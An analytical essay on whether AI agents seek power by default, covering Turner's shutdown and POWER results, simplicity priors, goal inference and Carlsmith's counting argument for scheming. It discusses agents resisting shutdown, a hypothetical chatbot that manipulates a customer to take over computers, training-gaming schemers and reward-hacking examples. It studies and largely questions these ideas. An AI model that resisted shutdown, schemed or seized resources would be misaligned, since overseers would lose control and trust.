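*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves a general version of this result. It considers agents whose utilities are random and assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes the probability of an assignment. Such an agent is equally likely to choose either of two options if the outcomes of one are a relabelled copy of the outcomes of the other. A simplicity prior generally doesn't meet the swapping condition.

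The same work gives a reason for random agents to prefer survival. Death leaves an agent with a single probability distribution over outcomes, and with some idealisation, a survivor could get the same distribution by doing nothing. But this reason no longer applies if outcomes include the agent's own actions, because a survivor that does nothing still has a different history from an agent that shut down.

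The prediction from equal counting therefore depends on what goals can refer to. For ten steps with the lamp, it is:

| What the goal scores | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after staying on | Share of goals that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour of the lamp | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| Whole sequence of colours | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| Whole sequence of keys and colours | 512 | 512 | 50% |

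In 2021 Turner found the same pattern for an agent that flips pixels in a webcam image and "dies" if it starts with the first pixel. One reader compared this to an experiment with chess programs that gave positions random scores. Programs that searched further ahead still beat those that searched less far ahead. A move that leaves more options leads to more positions, and the best of many random scores is usually higher than the best of a few. The deeper-searching programs therefore tended to keep their pieces mobile, which is also a good strategy in chess.

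The 50% in the last row depends on recording key presses after shutdown. If the history ended at shutdown, shutting down would leave only one history, and staying on would again get 99.8%.

### What a short program can score

Fifty key presses give 2^50 histories, about 10^15. A table with one bit per history would take up about 140 terabytes. A short program can't contain such a table, so it has to calculate scores by a rule, for example by making the same check at every step and adding up the results.

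Shah used this fact to separate two kinds of agent. We can describe any agent as maximising some utility function, but some agents may also explicitly represent one internally. That function must be fairly simple, and Shah thought simple utility functions particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. He therefore expected, but did not prove, that most agents with an explicit utility function would be goal-directed.

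Turner made similar remarks in comment threads. The reward functions people write down usually add up points over time and depend on what the agent observes. They also tend to leave some way of earning points repeatedly that works in many situations, so the agent has a reason to protect itself and keep using it. Turner shared the intuition that random utility functions over histories might not lead to power-seeking, but suggested that a simplicity prior might put most of its probability on functions that do.

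The lamp example shows how this could happen. Each of these rules adds up points over ten steps:

| One point for each | Best score after shutdown | Best score after staying on | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with a green lamp | 0 | 10 | staying on |
| Step with a red lamp | 0 | 9 | staying on |
| Change of colour | 0 | 9 | staying on |
| Step with a dark lamp | 10 | 0 | shutdown |

If the four programs are equally long, staying on gets 75% of their weight, compared with 50% when all histories vary freely. Staying on keeps a majority when the four programs with reversed signs are added. An agent that minimizes red or minimizes changes can keep the lamp green, so it is indifferent between staying on and shutting down. Minimizing green favours shutdown, and minimizing darkness favours staying on. If all eight programs have equal weight, staying on gets four of the six that aren't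 indifferent, or 67%.

The 512 histories with a dark lamp resemble Thorstad's Dreamland because they differ only in presses on dead keys. A program that reads only the lamp must give them all the same score, so it doesn't matter how many there are. In this example, treating similar outcomes alike creates a majority for staying on. Thorstad points out that this abandons equal counting, and a defender of simplicity weighting can accept that point.

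### Simple goals that need no control

A short program can't score every history separately, but it doesn't have to score something that the agent controls better by staying on. It may score the agent's own key presses, which the agent can choose just as freely after shutdown:

| Rule | Best score after shutdown | Best score after staying on | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point if the first key is 0 | 1 | 0 | shutdown |
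| One point if the first key is 1 | 0 | 1 | staying on |
| One point for each press of 0 | 10 | 9 | shutdown |
| One point for each press of 1 | 9 | 10 | staying on |
| One point for repeating the previous key | 9 | 9 | neither |

Some of these programs may be shorter than any program about the lamp. The rule about repetition gives the agent no reason to stay on, even though it refers to a feature that recurs throughout the history and that the agent fully controls. Simplicity weighting leads to power-seeking only if the short programs mostly refer to features that the agent could no longer influence after shutdown.

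If the language treats the two keys alike, swapping 0 and 1 in any rule about keys gives another rule of the same length that favours the opposite first action. Staying on therefore gets exactly half of the strict weight of these rules, as it does under the equal count, however short the rules are.

At least one of Shah's counterexamples also has a short program. A utility function that rewards an agent for following a rule needs the program for that rule and a fixed piece of code that compares the rule with the agent's actions. If that code takes 10 bits, any rule with an L-bit program gives a utility function of at most L + 10 bits. The function for always choosing an action that starts with "A" may therefore be very short, although Shah did not regard such an agent as goal-directed. Another of his examples, an agent with a randomly generated action for every possible history, almost certainly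 has no short program, because its rule is a huge table without a pattern.

Simplicity weighting does not eliminate random twitching. Suppose the code for "reward exactly the following key presses" takes c bits, including the number of presses. With two keys, a goal that rewards one particular sequence of ten presses then has a program of c + 10 bits. There are 1,024 such goals, each with weight 2^(−(c + 10)), for a total weight of 2^(−c). The total is the same for fifty presses, apart from the effect of any extra bits needed to state the larger number. Half of these sequences start with shutdown.

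Turner used the ease of writing such programs to argue that simplicity would change the results for these goals in size but not in kind. This is in tension with his suggestion that power-seeking functions might have most of the probability. Which is right depends on how much probability the twitching goals have compared with the others. If the program that counts green steps is 5 bits shorter than the code for demanding a sequence, it outweighs all the ten-press sequences combined by 32 to 1, and if it is 5 bits longer, the ratio is reversed.

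### An Earth-like environment

Turner and a critic discussed the same problem for a much larger world, starting with the critic's example of a sales chatbot whose state is the text of the conversation so far. Every sequence of messages leads to a different state, so the possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, all states have the same POWER. Turner agreed but didn't see this as a problem, because an agent that only puts strings into a row of slots has no general reason to prefer one string to another.

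The critic then explained that the example was meant to include the rest of the world. The state would give the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, and the agent's messages would appear somewhere on it. One message might manipulate a customer into starting a process that takes over most of the world's computers and secures the payments that earn the agent its reward. But the physics could be so complex that each message leaves its own trace. The tree would then still branch equally, and equal counting would still give no predictions.

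Turner asked why most reward functions should favour such a message. The critic replied that the claim was not about most reward functions, and that reward functions with shorter descriptions deserve more credence. Turner answered that his theory might then not contradict the critic, since POWER can also be calculated under a simplicity prior. But he doubted that this prior would produce a tendency to seek power here, and thought it was up to the critic to show that it would.

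The critic next argued that any environment can be given a log that records all the agent's actions and affects nothing else. Different sequences of actions then always end in different states, and equal counting no longer predicts power-seeking. It would be strange if a harmless log could change how capable agents tend to behave.

Turner accepted that the tendency disappears for goals over the enlarged states. Almost all of these goals depend on the log, while the original goals depended only on the rest of the world. He added that the goals we might want to give an agent are usually much more structured than random preferences over logs. He still expected power-seeking for these more structured goals, perhaps because of a simplicity prior.

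Turner and the critic continued to disagree about how special the log is. Turner noted that it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, which a security camera could not do. He also thought there were many simple ways to reward entries in the log. The critic saw the log as one tiny object among many, and thought that few of the goals that refer to it have short descriptions.

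The length of a program for a goal about the log of actions depends on the programming language. If the program has to single out the log from a billion similar objects, this takes about 30 bits and divides the weight of every goal about the log by about a billion. But if each program receives the log as a separate input, as it does when goals range over histories of actions and observations, choosing that input may take a single bit.

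In the lamp example, if programs about the keys are so long that they have almost no weight, the four equally long lamp rules give staying on 75% of the strict weight. If the key programs have half of the strict weight, staying on gets 62.5%. Suppose instead that the language has a short name for darkness, which makes the program that rewards a dark lamp 2 bits shorter than the other three lamp rules. Staying on then gets 43% without the key programs and 46% with them. A simplicity prior can therefore make a prediction where equal counting makes none, but we have to find out which programs are short to know whether it predicts power-seeking.

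## What does the prior predict once the agent has been observed?

Before we have seen an agent act, a simplicity prior predicts little about shutdown. In the six-token language, renumbering the states alone cut the share of strict weight that favours continuing from 85% to 19%. Once we have watched the agent for a while, the same prior predicts its next actions much better, and the choice of language matters much less.

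### A limit on the total error

Ray Solomonoff proved the main result in 1978. It uses a version of the universal prior for sequences, in which M(x) is the probability that a coin-fed universal machine prints something that begins with x. Having seen x, an observer who uses M expects a 0 next with probability M(x0)/M(x). Suppose that the true source of the sequence is a computable probability distribution μ over zeros and ones. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, gives Solomonoff's bound as

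Σ E[(M(0 | x) − μ(0 | x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + constant, summed over all steps

where x is the sequence so far, E is the average over the sequences that μ generates, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ. An infinite sum of squared errors can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the observer's probabilities approach the true ones.

The proof relies on dominance and is easiest to follow for a source without randomness. If the shortest program for the whole sequence has K bits, M assigns every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). That probability is the product of the probabilities M assigned to each symbol in turn. Each time M assigns the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, the product shrinks by at least half, so this can happen at most K times. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) also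 shows that, for such a source, the probabilities M assigns to wrong symbols over the whole sequence add up to at most K · ln 2, or about 0.69 K.

An agent's actions depend on what it observes, so the programs need the observations as input. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this version of the prior and shows that the same kind of bound holds. Suppose an agent's behaviour comes from a 30-bit reward program, a 200-bit planner that turns rewards into actions, and a 70-bit description of the environment. Together they form a program of about 300 bits. There are then at most about 300 steps at which the observer gives the agent's actual action a probability of one half or less, however long the agent acts.

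A badly chosen reference machine adds a limited number of errors. If translating the 300-bit program into that machine's language takes another 100 bits, the limit rises to 400 errors. Before any observation, the same 100 bits could change the odds between two goals by a factor of about 10^30.

However, the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, and Rathmanner and Hutter point out that it guarantees nothing about any single prediction. They also state that, for computable sequences, the probability M assigns to a wrong symbol at step n is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a factor that does not depend on n. This probability is higher at steps whose number is easy to describe, such as step 2^20, because a program that changes its behaviour there is shorter than one that changes at a typical step nearby.

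This matters for shutdown, which an agent may get to choose only once. If the first opportunity comes after a million ordinary steps, a wrong prediction about it counts as only one of the 300 permitted errors.

### Five episodes in the six-token language

A small example shows how observation changes the weights. We consider only the expressions of up to three tokens, label shutdown as state 0, and suppose that we see the agent end in state 1. We assume that the agent acts optimally and, if indifferent, picks each of the four final states with probability 1/4.

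The observation rules out every goal that ranks state 0 or state 3 first, including `s`. This leaves the constant goals, with a weight of 95 (in 216ths), and the programs `= 1 s` and `= s 1`, with a combined weight of 2. An agent with a constant goal had only a 1/4 chance of ending this way, so we divide the weight of those goals by four. This gives 23.75 against 2, or 92% to 8%, so the agent probably has no preference, even though it did exactly what the two programs reward.

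If the agent keeps ending in state 1, each further episode divides the weight of the constants by four again:

| Episodes seen, all ending in state 1 | Constant goals | Programs that reward state 1 | Chance that the next episode ends in state 1 | Chance that the agent continues next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1% | 18% | 78% |
| 1 | 92% | 8% | 31% | 77% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 44% | 81% |
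| 3 | 43% | 57% | 68% | 89% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| 5 | 4% | 96% | 97% | 99% |

(In the top row, the remaining 34% belongs to goals that favour state 0 or state 3.)

After the agent continues in the first episode, the chance that it will continue next time falls slightly, because the episode eliminates `s`, which was the main reason to expect it to continue. The episode also removes the effect of renumbering. If shutdown is state 3, the chance of continuing starts at 55% instead of 78%, but after one episode that ends in state 1, it is 77% under both numberings, and the two chances remain equal from then on.

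Goals with longer programs take more evidence to establish. The program `= s + 1 1`, which rewards state 2, has a weight of 1/7,776, while all the constants in the full language together have a weight of one half. If the agent always ends in state 2, this program overtakes the constants after six episodes.

These figures assume that an indifferent agent chooses at random. Suppose instead that it has a fixed habit of ending in one particular state, and that the four possible habits are equally probable. After the first episode, constant goals again have 92% of the probability and the two programs have 8%. The agent is then certain to end in state 1 under both explanations, so further episodes don't change these odds. We remain 92% confident that the agent is indifferent, even though we can predict its behavior perfectly.

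### Why simplicity does not reveal the goal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. In their framework, a planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, even a rule full of biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if the planner turns that reward function into π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, so the observer has nothing more to learn from watching.

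Every reward function is compatible with π under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. One might expect a simplicity prior to dismiss such contrived explanations. But three of them are among the simplest available:

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π prescribes, otherwise 0 | To follow π |
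| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π prescribes, otherwise 0 | Not to follow π |

The three pairs are so simple because a fixed piece of code can build any of them from the shortest compatible pair. The code runs that pair's planner on its reward function, which produces π, and then builds the new pair from π. If the code takes at most c bits, each of the three pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. The sign reversal described earlier also adds at most c bits to any pair.

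The argument needs a language in which these operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could favour the true pair instead.

A simplicity prior prefers the three degenerate pairs to the true one only if the true pair is also noticeably longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but state this only as a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person's goals and biases contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the account would have to specify how large this effect is for chocolate and for wine. It would also have to classify actions as mistakes or preferences, a classification that the policy alone does not provide. People from different cultures disagree about such classifications, and people's assessments of their own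 values can change with the order of the questions.

A critic replied that the true pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. The critic also thought the argument proves too much. An empty initial state and a law that lists every event could equally explain the history of the universe, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Armstrong answered that, even without the conjecture, simplicity still fails to distinguish a goal from its reversal.

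How well the prior separates an ordinary description of an agent from a reversed one depends on the language. An agent that minimises its electricity use can be described as maximising the negative of electricity use, or as wanting to use electricity and always choosing the worst action for that purpose. Each description needs one minus sign, so the two may be equally probable. For an agent that maximises the state's number, the reversed description needs two extra minus signs. If each minus sign is one token chosen from six, the prior favours the ordinary description by 36 to 1, or 97%. This preference comes entirely from the language, and observing the agent never changes it.

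Penalising slow programs does not remove the problem either. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that a planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because some degenerate pairs have a trivial planner and others have a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures that follow one pair in some states and another in other states.

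*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the inference of rewards from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) more generally. It finds that its analysis stays largely the same if one adds prior knowledge about the reward or assumes the learning method favours certain reward functions.

People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality and plausible goals, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. The worked example makes one such assumption, that the agent acts optimally. This rules out the reversed goals immediately, and random tie-breaking lets repeated observation rule out the constant ones.

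### Predicting an agent without knowing its goal

The result does not affect the convergence bound, because an observer can predict actions without separating their cause into a planner and a goal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. Either theory can be used to make predictions, even though no experiment can change their relative odds.

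If two pairs produce the same policy in every situation, they also give the same prediction about whether the agent will avoid shutdown, so someone who only wants that prediction does not need to choose between them. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes this aim from finding out what people want in order to satisfy their preferences.

The choice between pairs matters if someone keeps the goal but changes the planner. Suppose that an agent has always ended in state 1, and that we now give its inferred goal to a perfect planner that breaks ties at random:

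| Explanation of the old behaviour | Behaviour with a perfect planner |
|---|---|
| It wanted state 1 and planned well | Always ends in state 1 |
| It wanted nothing and had a habit | Shuts down a quarter of the time |
| It wanted to avoid state 1 and always chose the worst action | Shuts down a third of the time |

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy someone follows to help a person with unknown goals, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible. Observing the person cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

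Two explanations can also fit everything seen so far but predict different behaviour in a new situation, even if we know that the agent plans perfectly. The program `+ = 1 s = s = 1 s` gives a reward of 2 to state 1, 1 to shutdown and 0 to the other two states. It predicts the same behaviour as `= 1 s` while state 1 is available. If someone closes off state 1, an agent with the longer program always shuts down, while an agent with `= 1 s` is indifferent between the three remaining states and shuts down a third of the time.

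The longer program has nine tokens instead of three, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 46,656. A thousand more episodes with state 1 open would leave that ratio unchanged. Our prediction of what the agent will do once state 1 closes therefore depends on the original prior and its language, as all our predictions did before we saw the agent.

### Inferring goals in practice

Orseau and colleagues developed a method that can do this kind of inference on a computer. It compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, one that the system is a device, which reacts to its inputs according to fixed rules, and the other that it is an agent, which chooses actions that serve a goal. The method gives each explanation a prior probability of one half and updates by Bayes' rule.

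The test uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it. These inputs have 24 combinations, each with four possible moves, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible sets of deterministic rules. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and takes the best move with probability 1 − ε, where ε is an unknown error rate. The method averages over many rule sets, goals and error rates.

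Converted to odds, their results for several paths are roughly as follows:

| Path | Favoured explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | device | more than 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |
| Towards magenta, then to green, if agents may change goals | agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
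| The same path, if agents keep one goal | device | 1 trillion to 1 |

The last two rows use the same path, but the conclusion reverses when the assumed planner lets agents change their minds. From about step 3 to step 19 of this path, the triangle was clearly no longer heading for the magenta balloon but could have been heading for any of the other three. During such a stretch, an observer can predict many of the next moves without knowing the goal.

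The experiment used four equally weighted goals and no simplicity prior. Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, which weights each reward function by the length of its program. That version can't be computed exactly, and it brings back the degenerate pairs, because a reward function can reward the triangle for following a device's rules, as in Shah's construction. If this adds 10 bits to the program, the odds that a system following deterministic rules is a device rather than a perfectly optimising agent can never exceed about 1,000 to 1. The experiment's odds of more than 250 million to 1 for running in circles were possible only because the four goals did not include such rewards.

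A similar ceiling applies in the other direction, because a device's program can contain a planner and a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest raising this ceiling with a speed prior, which also penalises running time. But their method does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each goal's program twice.

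Simon McGregor, who co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, later helped to formulate a challenge to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes an agent by a goal and the environment the agent supposedly believes it is in. Every deterministic policy is the unique best policy for some such description. The proof, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), constructs an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step until the system first deviates from the policy, and no chance after that. The existence of a fitting goal therefore can't distinguish agents from other deterministic systems.

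This does not refute the method of Orseau and colleagues, which also considers the prior weight of the goals that fit. The constructed environment contains a copy of the policy, so describing that environment takes about as many bits as describing the policy directly. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank descriptions, and they doubt that this description would often usefully explain a real agent.

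A stricter rule would attribute a goal to a system only if every policy that achieves the goal equally well takes many more bits to describe than the goal and the agent's beliefs do. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs. If the agent wants nothing, the simplest policy does equally well. If it wants to follow π, the goal is about as long as π itself. If it wants not to follow π, almost any simple policy does better. But the rule would also exclude an agent that pursues a short goal badly, and the problem of separating goals from mistakes would remain for such agents.

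*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) addresses a narrower question. It measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system optimises a given utility function. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with those of an agent that updates its beliefs and acts optimally on them. Two systems with the same behaviour can differ in this respect, so their internal states may provide evidence that their actions do not.

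## Do the goals of trained AI systems follow such a prior?

In the examples so far, the agent's goal was drawn at random from a prior. AI systems get whatever goals they have from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output for each input) until its outputs score well. No step of this process draws a random program. A simplicity prior could still describe the resulting goals if networks tend towards simple behaviour and simple behaviour comes from goals with short programs.

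### How unevenly networks weight functions

There is good evidence that networks favour simple behaviour. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven binary inputs and return a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. The frequency of a function f in this sample estimates P(f), the probability that a network with random parameters computes f.

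They estimated a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs in a row and measuring how well a standard compression method could shorten them. As in the coding theorem, P(f) falls roughly in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the estimated complexity. Over all functions, P(f) varies by about 38 orders of magnitude.

Mingard and colleagues compare the ranking of functions by probability with Zipf's law, under which the function in place r has probability 1/(128 · ln 2 · r). If the law held for all 2^128 functions, the most probable ones would have these shares:

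| Most probable functions | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 8.4% |
| 1 million | 16% |
| 10^19 | 50% |

Under Zipf's law, the effective number of functions is about 4,800, which is tiny compared with 10^38 but far too many to work out the network's behaviour from a short list. On the register machine from 2002, by contrast, a single program has 99% of the weight.

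As complexity increases, the number of functions grows as fast as the probability of each one shrinks, so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. This can't hold for a universal machine with unlimited program lengths, but it can for a network with only 2^128 possible functions.

A slightly weaker preference for simplicity would upset the balance. If P(f) were proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level of complexity would grow with complexity, and the 128-bit level would have about 7,000 times the probability of the 0-bit level. Mingard and colleagues produced a weaker preference by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always computed a complex one.

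This difference persisted after training. Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data perfectly, and one picked at random from these would do no better than chance on the test. When the correct function was simple, the network with the strong preference for simplicity did much better than chance and clearly better than the other network. Both did badly on very complex functions. Multiplying the probabilities for random networks by a measure of fit to the data also predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be.

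Experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern, although those networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues think that other biases, which come from the training algorithm, probably contributed much to recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

### Why a simple function is not a simple goal

The preference for simplicity in networks differs from the universal prior in a way that matters for proofs, because a simple function can still be very unlikely to appear in a random network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) discuss an example in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the same work. A function of five inputs that returns 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal has as its outputs the pattern 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 100 million random networks.

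The universal prior gives every object at least 2^(−K) of the weight, so a simple function like this could not have a negligible probability. The corresponding formula for networks gives only an upper limit, so complex functions must be improbable, but a simple function may be improbable too. Turner's 2021 proof of a minimum probability for power-seeking goals relies on the lower limit, so it does not apply to networks.

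A more basic difficulty is that these results concern functions from inputs to outputs. If a network controls an agent, that function is the agent's policy, and a simple goal may require a complicated policy. For example, the rule for deciding who has won a chess game takes a few lines of code, but a table of the best move in every position would be enormous and would probably have no obvious pattern.

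The simplest policies may also be weak evidence about goals. In the lamp example, a network that always presses 0 shuts down at once, and one that always presses 1 stays on. Both functions are constant, so a preference for simple functions doesn't favor either one. Either policy also fits many goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

A preference for short programs could affect goals indirectly. In the earlier example, a 300-bit program contains a planner and a 30-bit goal. Replacing the goal with a 40-bit one lowers the weight of the whole program by a factor of about 1,000, the same as if we had weighted the goals alone. But if a 100-bit program that encodes a fixed habit scores just as well in training, it outweighs the 300-bit planning agent by a factor of 2^200.

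More varied training makes such habits less competitive, because an agent that faces thousands of different tasks would need a separate habit for many of them, while one planner might serve for all. The case for applying a simplicity prior to goals is therefore strongest for general-purpose systems that plan. Even for these systems, it assumes that the kind of simplicity the network favors resembles short program length. This may not hold, since a network with ten layers performs only ten rounds of calculation per output and may be unable to run a planner whose program is short but takes many steps.

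### What reward does in training

Turner's 2021 essays often read the goal directly from the reward function that the designers wrote, which might avoid this problem, but he later rejected that approach. In a note added to one of the essays in 2023, he called its narrow technical claims correct but the essay practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. In 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the essay that contains the simplicity bound.

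His objection is easiest to see in the update rule of a simple policy-gradient method, a common type of reinforcement learning:

change in θ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, η is a small step size, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in state s. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The parameters move in that direction by an amount proportional to R, the reward that followed the action, but the network need not contain any representation of R.

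Suppose an agent in the five-state environment never enters room B during training. Two reward functions differ only in room B, where one gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 100. Their optimal policies may differ, but if the random choices in training are the same, both functions produce the same updates and therefore the same network.

Turner's objection does not refute the orbit theorem or show that trained systems avoid seeking power. We could still apply the theorem to the goals that networks have after training, if they have any, but we would need a prior over the results of training. We can infer little about that prior from the length of the reward program alone.

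### Counting the settings of a training process

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces goals with settings. A setting θ is whatever the designers can vary, such as the reward function. θ no longer means the network's parameters. Training turns a setting into a policy, possibly with some randomness. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the resulting agent reaches an outcome in the set A.

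The process is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) into one that makes B more probable than A. By the same pairing argument as in the orbit theorem, at least as many settings in every orbit then favour B as favour A. If n such permutations turn the settings that favour A into n non-overlapping sets, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

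The theorem doesn't require optimal behaviour or a goal. Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision rule for Pac-Man with a dial numbered from 1 to 6. Pac-Man runs into a ghost if the dial is at 1 and survives at the other five settings. A rule that makes Pac-Man run into the ghost at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

They also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game about exploring a temple full of traps. The designers assign points to items such as keys and swords, and the agent scores the points for the items it holds at the end. The learning algorithm DQN, from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, however the points are assigned. A better algorithm can find the sword a few rooms away. If it trains an agent to take the key and stay in the first room, then training with the point values of the key and the sword swapped should produce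 an agent that leaves to get the sword.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable and so, for most settings, more likely to produce power-seeking agents. An algorithm plausibly has to be flexible to be useful, but flexibility alone does not determine which outcomes are easy to reach.

The count also depends on what the training process responds to. Turner and Tadepalli consider a starting position with five actions, where the agent dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If training responds only to the reward for the first action, at least four times as many settings favour the four fatal actions as favour the ladder. If training responds to the final outcome, most settings favour the ladder, because survival leads to many more outcomes. We need to know how the training process works to know which count applies.

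Even if we counted the settings correctly, we would still need to know which ones designers choose. If the Pac-Man dial is set to 1 by default and nobody changes it, every Pac-Man runs into the ghost, although five of the six settings favour survival. A simplicity prior may fit best here, because designers write reward functions as programs and often keep them short. The prior would then describe the reward functions used in training, and the training process would determine the goals of the trained system.

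Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build a dangerous system. They note that an agent may seek power for purposes its designers share, and give the example of a robot that maps its surroundings and should prevent its own deactivation.

### What should a counting argument count?

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which a system performs well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for expecting it. Almost any long-term goal might give a system a reason to behave well until training is over, whereas only a narrow range of goals would make it behave well for other reasons. So there seem to be more ways for training to produce a schemer than a system that behaves well for other reasons.

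Carlsmith does not treat such arguments as proof. Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25% that a system would scheme if it were somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation and had been trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. This figure is his personal judgement, not the share of goals that would lead to scheming. He also notes that systems can seek power without scheming in this sense, so a low probability of scheming would not settle whether they seek power.

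Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks can't learn, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed on it. In the seven-input experiment, only one of the 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the 64 training examples is completely correct. Counting would therefore predict poor results on the other 64 inputs, yet trained networks often do well on them.

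Defenders of counting replied that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of behaviours. An approximate calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose that each of 128 levels of complexity has 1/128 of the total probability and that a level of K bits contains 2^K equally probable functions. A correct function of 20 bits then has probability 2^(−27). If the other functions match the 64 training labels only by chance, those that fit have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−64). The correct function is then favoured by about 140 billion to 1, even though it is vastly outnumbered. (In reality the odds are much lower, because many simple functions resemble the correct one and match its labels more often than chance would suggest.)

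This reply explains why networks can generalise, but like the earlier count of bit strings, it does not support the original conclusion that most trained systems scheme. That conclusion came from counting goals, and counting parameter settings instead could reverse it. Belrose and Pope's objection is also limited, because networks' success on new data does not show that schemers occupy few parameter settings.

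For small Boolean functions, we can answer such a question by experiment. Running a network on all 128 inputs shows which function it computes, and repeating this with random parameters lets us estimate how often each function occurs. For goals, we would also need a way to tell which goal each network has, and its behaviour alone may not reveal that.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Suppose that we did know that most trained systems had goals for which power is useful. Thorstad argues that this would still be far from showing that they endanger humanity. He separates three claims that people often treat as one:

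- Power would raise the chance of achieving many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents would probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's wording of instrumental convergence moves from the first claim to the second, but the argument for catastrophic risk needs the third. Thorstad says that the orbit theorem mainly helps to show that an agent already pursuing something harmful would resist shutdown, not that an agent would pursue something harmful in the first place. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve a range of goals, which could include drinking green tea or saving whales.

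Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future would gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad finds little argument that an agent that keeps its options open would also take resources at others' expense. He cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys and later collected keys while ignoring the chests. But he considers these errors much too small to support the third claim, which would require an agent to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or to value some other goal so highly that it outweighed everything else.

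He expects more capable systems to make fewer errors of this kind because they understand instructions better. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give all humans tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

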